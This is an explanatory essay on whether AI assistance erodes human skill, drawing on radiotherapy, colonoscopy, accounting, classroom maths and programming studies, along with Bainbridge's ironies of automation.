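# Can AI Be Designed to Keep People in the Loop Without Eroding Their Skill?

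## Why might a human in the loop lose skill?

A human in the loop is a person who must contribute to, approve or be able to override what an automated system does. Hospitals and companies rely on this arrangement to catch a machine's mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). These rules depend on the person still being able to tell good work from bad. People mostly acquire that ability by doing the work, so if a machine does it instead, the people whose approval makes the machine acceptable may lose the ability to judge it.

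### An oncologist's signature

Radiotherapy is a good example because the division of labour is so clear. Over about two weeks, a hospital team turns a cancer patient's CT scan into a plan that concentrates radiation on the tumour and spares the healthy tissue around it. To do this, the team needs outlines of the "organs at risk", such as the bladder or the spinal cord, on each of up to a hundred cross-sectional images. Staff used to draw all of these by hand. A clinical scientist told Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026, *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*) that this took between half an hour and two hours per patient. An AI program now produces a draft in five or ten minutes. Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 professionals at five English cancer centres, all with at least a year's experience of such programs.

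An oncologist at one of these centres still outlines the tumour herself, reviews the draft organ outlines, signs off the treatment plan and answers for the result. But she traces a spinal cord through image after image far less often. One oncologist estimated that about 75% of the drafts need no change, about 25% need adjusting and perhaps 2% are so far off that the doctor has to start again. Some errors are crude. With a patient lying face down, one program put the head of the thigh bone outside the body and swapped left and right.

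No one interviewed by Baeza and colleagues reported regretting the change. Staff described the old work as tedious and spent the time they saved on better treatment plans and newer techniques. "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps," one oncologist said. They also had little spare capacity. The *ROECSG report* on AI in radiation oncology cites American workforce data from 2023 in which 93% of practitioners reported staff shortages and 53% acknowledged treatment delays. Without the program, patients may therefore wait longer.

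Oncologists had long let radiographers draft some of the outlines, and clinicians said they review a draft the same way whether a colleague or a program made it, so little has changed for oncologists. The change matters more for radiographers, who learned what a correct outline looks like by drawing drafts and might one day review other people's. Senior staff at the English centres saw that newcomers could miss this practice, and still train them to outline by hand before they use the program.

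### One tool, two uses

Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task, and automation means having the machine do the task in the person's place. The same outlining program can do either, depending on how the oncologist uses it. Suppose she outlines a bladder herself, then opens the program's version and looks into the differences. The program has helped her do the task. If she starts from the program's finished draft and corrects it, the program has automated the drawing while augmenting her work on the plan as a whole. If she signs at the end of a long day without really looking, the program has automated the review too, even if the hospital's paperwork lists her as the reviewer.

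Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, build this point into a scale of five levels. The AI supplies information at the first level, gives advice at the second, prepares an action that a person must confirm at the third, acts within set bounds at the fourth, and manages care adaptively at the fifth. They assign a level to a particular task and action within its workflow, so one product may have several levels in the same hospital. The scale is based mainly on who has the authority to act and does not measure how much of the work the person does. For example, an oncologist can have full authority over every outline without drawing any of them.

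Skill loss can depend on the user as well as the workflow. In *AI as Teammate*, a framework for medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) count a tool as augmenting learners if they stay in charge of the reasoning and evaluate the tool's output. The same tool takes over the reasoning if a learner knows too little to verify that output.

Cognitive offloading is handing part of the thinking that a task requires to an external aid. A shopping list is a mostly harmless example. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It is not itself a loss of skill, since a fully competent doctor can show it on her first day with a program. But the two can reinforce each other, because a doctor who has let a program draw outlines for years may be slower to notice a bad one. When she misses a wrong outline, an observer cannot tell whether she could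 have caught it but didn't look, or looked but lacked the skill to see the error, either because she had lost that skill or because she never had it.

### What counts as losing a skill

Telling those cases apart requires taking the AI away. The relevant measure of skill is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI, and it can fall while performance with the AI improves. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." The measure is limited because checking an outline and drawing one are different tasks, and someone who has become slow at drawing outlines might still be a sharp reviewer of them.

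Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. An oncologist who qualified fifteen years ago risks deskilling, while a trainee who starts this year risks never-skilling and has no earlier competence to refresh. *Contouring in transition* surveyed 163 radiotherapy professionals in German-speaking countries and found that about two thirds used AI outlining routinely and nearly half were concerned that trainees' understanding of cross-sectional anatomy would suffer. The survey recorded this concern but did not test anyone's knowledge of anatomy. Never-skilling is easy for others to miss. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which the learner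 acquires a flawed skill that passes for competence.

Judgment is the skill of deciding well in a particular case that no rule settles. Tracing a spinal cord also takes skill, but two competent people will produce much the same line. Deciding how much risk to the bladder to accept for a better chance against the tumour takes judgment, because the answer depends on the patient. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome must stay with human clinicians however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. Their argument is about who should decide, and a doctor who keeps that responsibility could still lose the ability to decide well.

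It is also unclear how cleanly drudgery can be separated from work that builds skill. Tracing organs for hours may be pure drudgery, as most of the English staff thought, or it may teach young doctors the anatomy on which their later judgments depend. Much of the disagreement about AI and skill comes from this uncertainty.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how supervision can undermine the supervisor. It discusses industrial plants, with examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. The operator must check that the machine is working properly and take over when it fails or meets a case it cannot handle.

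A person who has to take over when an automated system fails needs practised skills. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

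When operators have to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the situation calls for unusual actions. They need to be more skilled than average just when disuse has made them less skilled. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who are monitoring an automated plant and must act at once don't have that time.

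Monitoring is also hard. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that the monitor must be skilled, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it. The operator can judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, but cannot check them step by step as fast as the computer makes them.

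Her argument also applied to future operators. The first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators who relied on skills from their earlier jobs, and nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills. She was describing what is now called never-skilling. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. As remedies, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

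This only partly fits the oncologist. She rarely has to act within seconds, and she can check the outline against the scan. Correcting one draft in four also gives her regular practice, though a more accurate program would give her less. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gains plenty of experience in the ordinary course of work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a program makes an error in 25% of drafts and the reviewer misses 1% of those errors, so 0.25% of drafts go through with a mistake. If the program improves until it errs in only 0.5% of drafts, the reviewer would have to miss half the errors for as many to get through. Care can therefore become safer on average even if reviewers lose much of their skill. But the remaining errors may be the subtle or dangerous ones, and the hospital would have to rely on those less skilled reviewers whenever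 the program was down. Only evidence from people at work can show how quickly skill falls as programs improve.

The program's share of the work is likely to grow in any case. Putz and Fietkau (2025), in *The increasing role of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, think AI could automate virtually every step of treatment planning, and that resistance is unlikely to succeed given the shortage of staff. They want to keep medical oversight, and they urge radiation oncologists to become experts in AI so that the field does not lose its core competency to outsiders. That may well protect the profession, but a doctor could become an expert in AI while losing the skill of planning a treatment.

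Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An agent can generate plans and actions faster than its user can read them while repeatedly asking for permission to continue, and users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This goes further than the claim that skills fade without use, because it makes supervision itself part of the cause.

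### Three positions

People who accept Bainbridge's mechanism still disagree about what can be done.

Some people, including Mitchell and colleagues, think good design can preserve judgment, despite the gloomy diagnosis Mitchell and colleagues give. Their many proposals include regular exercises without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and what amounts to a decide-first design, in which the person records a decision before seeing the AI's. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara likewise wants organisations to design AI around skill development from the start. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A more serious doubt is whether the benefits last, since an interface might make an oncologist look more closely today without making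 her more capable next year.

Another view is that skill grows only when the stakes are real. Exercises would then lack what builds skill, which is the possibility of harming a patient and having to answer for it. Bainbridge partly supports this view, since she thought operators learn a process only through use and feedback. But a simulator gives feedback with nobody at risk, and she recommended simulators, though she pointed out that no one can simulate an unknown fault. If skill does require real stakes, drills preserve less of it than they appear to. Having a doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer may also preserve less if she knows the AI will catch her mistakes. Someone would sometimes have to be fully in charge, and patients would bear some of the risk.

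The remaining position is that people cannot easily practise judgment in some places and hand it over in others. The English cancer centres are counting on oncologists to do this, with the program handling the organs and the oncologist keeping the tumour and the plan. The doubt goes back to Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by habit, as they weigh the particulars of one ordinary decision after another. Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of digital media, describes this wisdom as a context-sensitive capacity for self-correcting judgment that grows with practice. He fears that autonomous systems will take away the chances to practise it.

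How much skill people lose depends a lot on transfer, the carrying over of skill gained on one task to a different task. If judgment transfers widely, practice in a few well-chosen areas might maintain all of it, but if it transfers poorly, people will lose skill in each area they hand over, even if they keep practising in others. A sceptic can also argue that deferring becomes a habit, so a doctor who defers to the program all morning will not readily stop at noon. Somebody also has to choose which cases to hand over, and that takes judgment about work they may no longer do.

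## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

Bainbridge's argument predicts that experts who stop doing a task will get worse at it. This is hard to test in workplaces because researchers need to compare how well experts performed before they had AI with how well they later perform without it, and organisations rarely switch off a useful tool. Colonoscopy is the main exception, because hospitals routinely record what doctors find and several have run studies with an AI program on for some patients and off for others.

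### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. Doctors generally do better with the program on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it.

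Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined what doctors find when an AI detection program is off. Four Polish centres installed the program in late 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before installation with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the program.

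Before the program was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than six points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Patients in the later group were slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), and more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences have opposite effects on the number of adenomas expected. But the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and for more than a third of patients the researchers did not know the reason for the examination. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. She also points out that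 the paper does not report withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back. Without it, nobody can tell whether the doctors had become less perceptive or had started to hurry. The study also included only 19 doctors, and each did too few procedures for them to be compared individually.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites another published objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not significantly decline. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per patient. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, where the average was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. If the doctors did lose something,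 it was probably the ability to spot minor growths or the patience to look for them.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also reports a detection rate of 25.3% with the program on, which is lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that they could not reach their old level even with the program. Or perhaps the patients that winter had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the six-point fall was not caused by AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, because the doctors in them may already have become worse at working unaided.

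The decline also came very fast for one caused by disuse. The study included 734 colonoscopies with the program on, about 39 per doctor, though the doctors may have used it on other patients too. They still worked unaided roughly half the time. Under those conditions, people with decades of practice probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention seems more likely. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detection program was on, and a doctor used to waiting for the marker might keep looking that way without it. Unaided performance falls in either case, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

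### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. A single Japanese centre put a detection program in half of its examination rooms and spread patients evenly between the rooms. The study ran from January 2021 to December 2023 and excluded novices. The researchers matched patients examined with the program to similar patients examined without it, giving 4,712 cases split equally between the two groups. They tracked the doctors' performance with a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor does not, so a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the score when plotted over time.

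Before the program arrived, some doctors already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients. They got better over the three years, including when they worked without the program. The unaided performance of doctors who started below 25% did not change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this reassuring and suggested that doctors who are already good at finding adenomas learn from the program. It also acknowledged that the study covered one centre and that some of the program's developers were on the study team. The developers had an interest in the result, but nothing suggests that they distorted it.

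In February 2026 the same journal printed an exchange about these data. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors had found more of the larger adenomas and more invasive cancers when the program was off. They suggested that the program distracts doctors from dangerous growths by flagging trivial ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, and that the program mainly helps doctors find small, subtle growths and was unlikely to help with cancers this large, which averaged about two centimetres across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had missed.

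The counts partly support the reply. In groups of the same size, the doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without the program and 72 with it, a small difference, but 31 invasive cancers without it and only 16 with it. If hidden differences between patients explain the gap in cancers, the groups were not very well matched, and the study's other comparisons between them become less trustworthy. The deskilling finding is less affected, because it rests on how the doctors' unaided results changed over time. Henry and East's worry is separate, since it concerns what doctors miss while the program is running.

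The two studies may have come out differently because they ran for different lengths of time. Three months might catch a temporary slump as doctors adjust to a new tool, while three years leaves room to recover and learn. The Japanese study also followed doctors' performance as it happened, whereas the Polish team collected its data afterwards. Doctors who know that someone is tracking their results may look harder. Neither experience nor starting ability is an obvious explanation. The editorial describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues studied only veterans. The Polish average of 28.4% would have put a doctor in the better Japanese group, although the patients may not be comparable.

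Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The Japanese doctors might have improved even more without it, and the Polish doctors might have performed worse that winter anyway.

### Taking the program away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right test. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, in a fixed order: without a detection program, with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, which the Norwegian registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate. Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two results do not come from rival research groups.

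Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. Their rate was 28.3% before the program, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was gone. None of these differences was statistically significant. (The seven less experienced doctors did better while the program was on, but the gain did not reliably last.)

This null result has limits. Individual doctors varied a lot: one of the six fell from 36.1% in the first phase to 28.5% in the last, while another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The group's confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. By a rough calculation, a true fall of two to five points would fit both the Norwegian and the Polish data, so the studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under five millimetres, and detection programs help most with small growths, which doctors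 might come to depend on them to find.

The program did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians even when it was on. People are unlikely to rely heavily on a tool that does not help them, so the Norwegians may have kept their skill because they never relied on the program much. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried the same brand of program for three months, saw no benefit and stopped using it. A tool that finds many more adenomas than its users do could be a harder test of whether experienced professionals keep their skill.

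### "My intuition is rusting"

Colonoscopy studies measure whether a doctor notices something on a screen. Planning radiotherapy takes more judgment, because several quite different plans may be acceptable and the best one depends on the patient. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a five-site North American hospital system through its first year with an AI program that drafts radiation dose plans, a bigger part of the job than the organ outlines that the English cancer centres handed over. The 42 participants included radiation oncologists, medical physicists, dosimetrists (who build the plans) and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while using the program.

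The program was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. After a few months, though, some staff became uneasy. A senior oncologist who used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan now did so less often, and said, "My intuition is rusting." A physicist found that all the program's suggestions had begun to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

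Most of the evidence for actual skill loss is self-reported. The researchers directly observed one change in behaviour. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the program's version. She was practising less, which is a reason to expect her skill to fade, but her plans remained acceptable. The nearest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch. They managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. The paper gives no times for this exercise and no earlier measurement to compare it with.

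The self-reports could overstate or understate the loss of skill. Staff discussed their worries in shared workshops, where one person's remark about losing instincts led others to reinterpret their own experience. Some also feared that administrators would cut jobs, and told the researchers that records of the program's mistakes helped them argue against this. But professionals are reluctant to admit that they have become worse at their work, and an oncologist whose intuition had dulled without her noticing would not have reported it.

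Experience seemed to offer some protection. Senior oncologists became more vigilant when a case was unusual, and one ignored the program for a difficult palliative patient. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even on complex cases. A few people made up their own exercises. One planned a case a week without AI, and a physicist ran a weekly bet for free coffee in which colleagues predicted the program's output before running it.

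Ehsan and colleagues added a display they call "social transparency" partway through the year, after staff complained that they were accepting suggestions they could not explain. The display appeared next to the program's proposed dose and showed which colleagues had worked on similar cases, what they had done, when and why. An oncologist could see, for example, that a colleague had changed a plan because the patient's visa limited how long treatment could last, information the program did not have. Only clinicians could see these notes, and the hospital kept them out of its performance data.

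Staff said the display helped them judge when to distrust the program and stop approving plans automatically. One oncologist said that in one month it had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the program had missed. Some also said that watching colleagues deal with hard cases had sharpened their own manual skills. Nobody tested this, and no group of staff worked without the display for comparison. The display probably made people look more carefully. But reading why a colleague rejected a plan is different from making a plan, and the researchers say the display cannot remove the underlying cause of the erosion. They then designed broader safeguards with the staff, including monthly planning drills without AI, but tested these only on imagined scenarios.

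### Accountants without their software

In the accounting case, an employer permanently took the tool away. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm in northern Europe that kept the books for other companies. Part of the job was to track how clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery lost value over time. This is complicated because the country's accounting and tax rules allow different amounts of depreciation, and small differences build up over the years and become hard to trace.

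In 2008 the firm bought software that did these calculations and produced finished tax reports. The fuller account of the case says the firm used it until 2015, about seven years, although an earlier report, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), says it was over a decade. The software worked extremely well, keeping up with changes in the law and even suggesting answers to questions from the tax office. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One recalled copying the suggested answers into replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. Another stopped paying attention during training, expecting the software to handle any new rule. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but never checked what the others knew.

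In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to put the whole company on one platform. The new system lacked these functions, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. The employee responsible for training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not add up. The accountants had left out a step that the old software performed automatically, and some had not known it existed. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's maker to trace the error and correct the reports.

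Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. The software makes a burdensome task easy, so people rely on it, and since nothing goes wrong, they stop following what it does, keeping up with the rules, and checking the results. Their skill then fades, which would make the task even harder to do by hand, so they have more reason to rely on the software. Managers go through a similar loop, in which they see good results and no reason to pay for training. In this case, people became complacent because the software was reliable.

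This case is stronger than the radiotherapy study in one way, because the failure showed up in tax reports that outsiders questioned. But nobody had measured the accountants' skill before 2008, and the researchers reconstructed what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people. In the first round they found only three employees who had used both systems, and one of them had never learned to do the work by hand, so hers was a case of never-skilling. Losing the in-house expert and switching to an unfamiliar system would have caused trouble even for accountants who had kept in practice. The old software also seems to have applied fixed tax rules rather than learned from data, although that probably makes little difference to someone who stops doing the calculations.

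The accountants did recover, though relearning was laborious. They studied the law, worked backwards from the old software's reports, solved example cases together and wrote manuals, and the firm made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, but clients had to put up with wrong figures in the meantime. An accounting firm can correct a tax report afterwards, whereas a hospital whose planning program fails has patients waiting for treatment that week.

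### How strong is the evidence?

For colonoscopy, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one direct study of how doctors perform after exposure to AI, the Polish one. The review treats that study's result as an early signal, because the season or a change in patients could also explain it. The Japanese and Norwegian studies make a large, general decline less likely, but they do not rule out a modest one. Margondai and colleagues call the field evidence contested and point to aviation, where researchers have studied automation for much longer.

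The colonoscopy results are little help in predicting what happens when people hand over a task completely, because the doctors in Poland and Japan kept working without AI for much of the time. This may be what protected the Japanese doctors, in which case their result supports regular unaided practice more than it supports relying on AI. The accountants had no such practice for seven years, and theirs is the clearest loss of skill in the three fields. One firm is not enough to establish a general rule, but Bainbridge would have expected this pattern.

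Researchers have also taken their best measurements on adenoma detection, which is easy to count but is a narrow visual skill and the least relevant to judgment. The radiotherapy study is much more relevant to judgment but has almost no measurements. A better study would randomly assign experienced staff, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test them all on the same difficult cases without AI. It should also slip some faulty AI suggestions into the test, because human oversight depends on people noticing such errors. None of these studies tested whether experts get worse at that after years of relying on AI.

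## Do beginners learn when AI helps them?

Beginners have no earlier skill to fall back on. In a theoretical paper, *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) argue that novices also lack the mental models needed to recognise a subtle error, so even a novice who tries to check the AI's output may find nothing wrong with it. They expect outcomes to vary most among people of middling skill, who can sense that an answer is wrong but often can't say why. They predict that those who look into it will learn quickly, while those who defer to the AI will stop improving.

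Beginners tend to gain the most from AI while they have it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as a large software firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggests replies during live chats. New agents initially resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. With the assistant, agents with less than a month on the job resolved about 0.7 more an hour, while those with over a year's experience resolved no more than before. After two months with the assistant, newcomers did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

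Based on these numbers, a manager would give the assistant to newcomers first. The numbers don't show whether newcomers are learning, because until the assistant is taken away, a new agent who copies good suggestions looks just like one who has become good at the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) measured that difference with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam both counted towards final grades, so pupils had a reason to take the exam seriously but also a reason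 to copy answers during practice.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, which would solve a problem if they asked. A third group had a guarded tutor based on the same model. Its instructions were to give hints but never the full answer, and they included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

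Pupils with only textbooks scored 28% on the practice problems. The open chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 percentage points, a 48% improvement, and the guarded tutor raised them by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, the textbook group scored 32%, the open chatbot group scored about five points, or 17%, lower, and the guarded tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

The guarded tutor therefore prevented the harm but taught the pupils nothing measurable beyond what they would have learned from a textbook. It more than doubled their practice scores without improving their exam results, so those scores overstated learning more than they did with the open chatbot.

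Bastani and colleagues think the open chatbot mainly served as a "crutch". Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" They also missed its arithmetic errors about as often as its reasoning errors, although they should have been able to catch a wrong sum if they were following the working. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it could also have done harm by misleading pupils. When it reasoned badly about a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem, but the researchers found no sign that the error carried over to the matching exam question.

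This evidence is indirect. On problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. A current model would solve almost all of these problems, so it would rarely mislead students, but they would be more tempted to copy from it. The experiment also cannot show whether the hints or the teachers' solutions made the guarded tutor safer, because the same group had both. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one design feature at a time.

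The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

People with years of experience in their profession can still be beginners with a new tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

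The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and could search the web. Half of them also had a chat assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap appeared at every level of coding experience. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

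The engineers with AI fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median engineer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs its functions, and the engineer had to learn how it does to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills people need most when they oversee AI-written code.

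Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
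| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts scored far higher than those who handed it the whole task, and took only two and a half minutes longer. Those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. Engineers who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in, despite the extra effort.

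These groups are tiny, though, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Apart from the top two people in the table, even the more successful AI users only matched the average of those who had no AI. Today's coding agents also leave less work to their users than this assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to do more damage to learning.

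In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers, most participants described learning through AI as shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as a programmer who grew up without AI. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers also said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things because they got those answers from AI. That probably gives seniors fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood. But these developers could be underestimating how much they learn. People are poor judges of their own learning, and the Turkish pupils overestimated theirs.

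### Giving up sooner

Using AI may also reduce how hard people try once they lose access to it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In one, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5, preloaded with the answers, for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

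The researchers excluded anyone in that experiment who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. The assistant made this bar easy to clear, so the AI group may have kept more people who were weak at fractions than the comparison group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people and screened everyone before the assistant appeared, the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but this difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

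In the repeat experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant reported using it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This fits the pattern among the Trio learners, but here too people chose how to use the tool. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it. They are unlikely to have learned fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on a short, easy pretest.

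The effect is more likely to be on effort than on knowledge, because adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. If this carries over to daily life, it would hurt beginners most, because they have the most failed attempts ahead of them. But participants earned the same whatever they solved and had just lost a helper without warning, so some may have been annoyed rather than less persistent. The researchers also tested them straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

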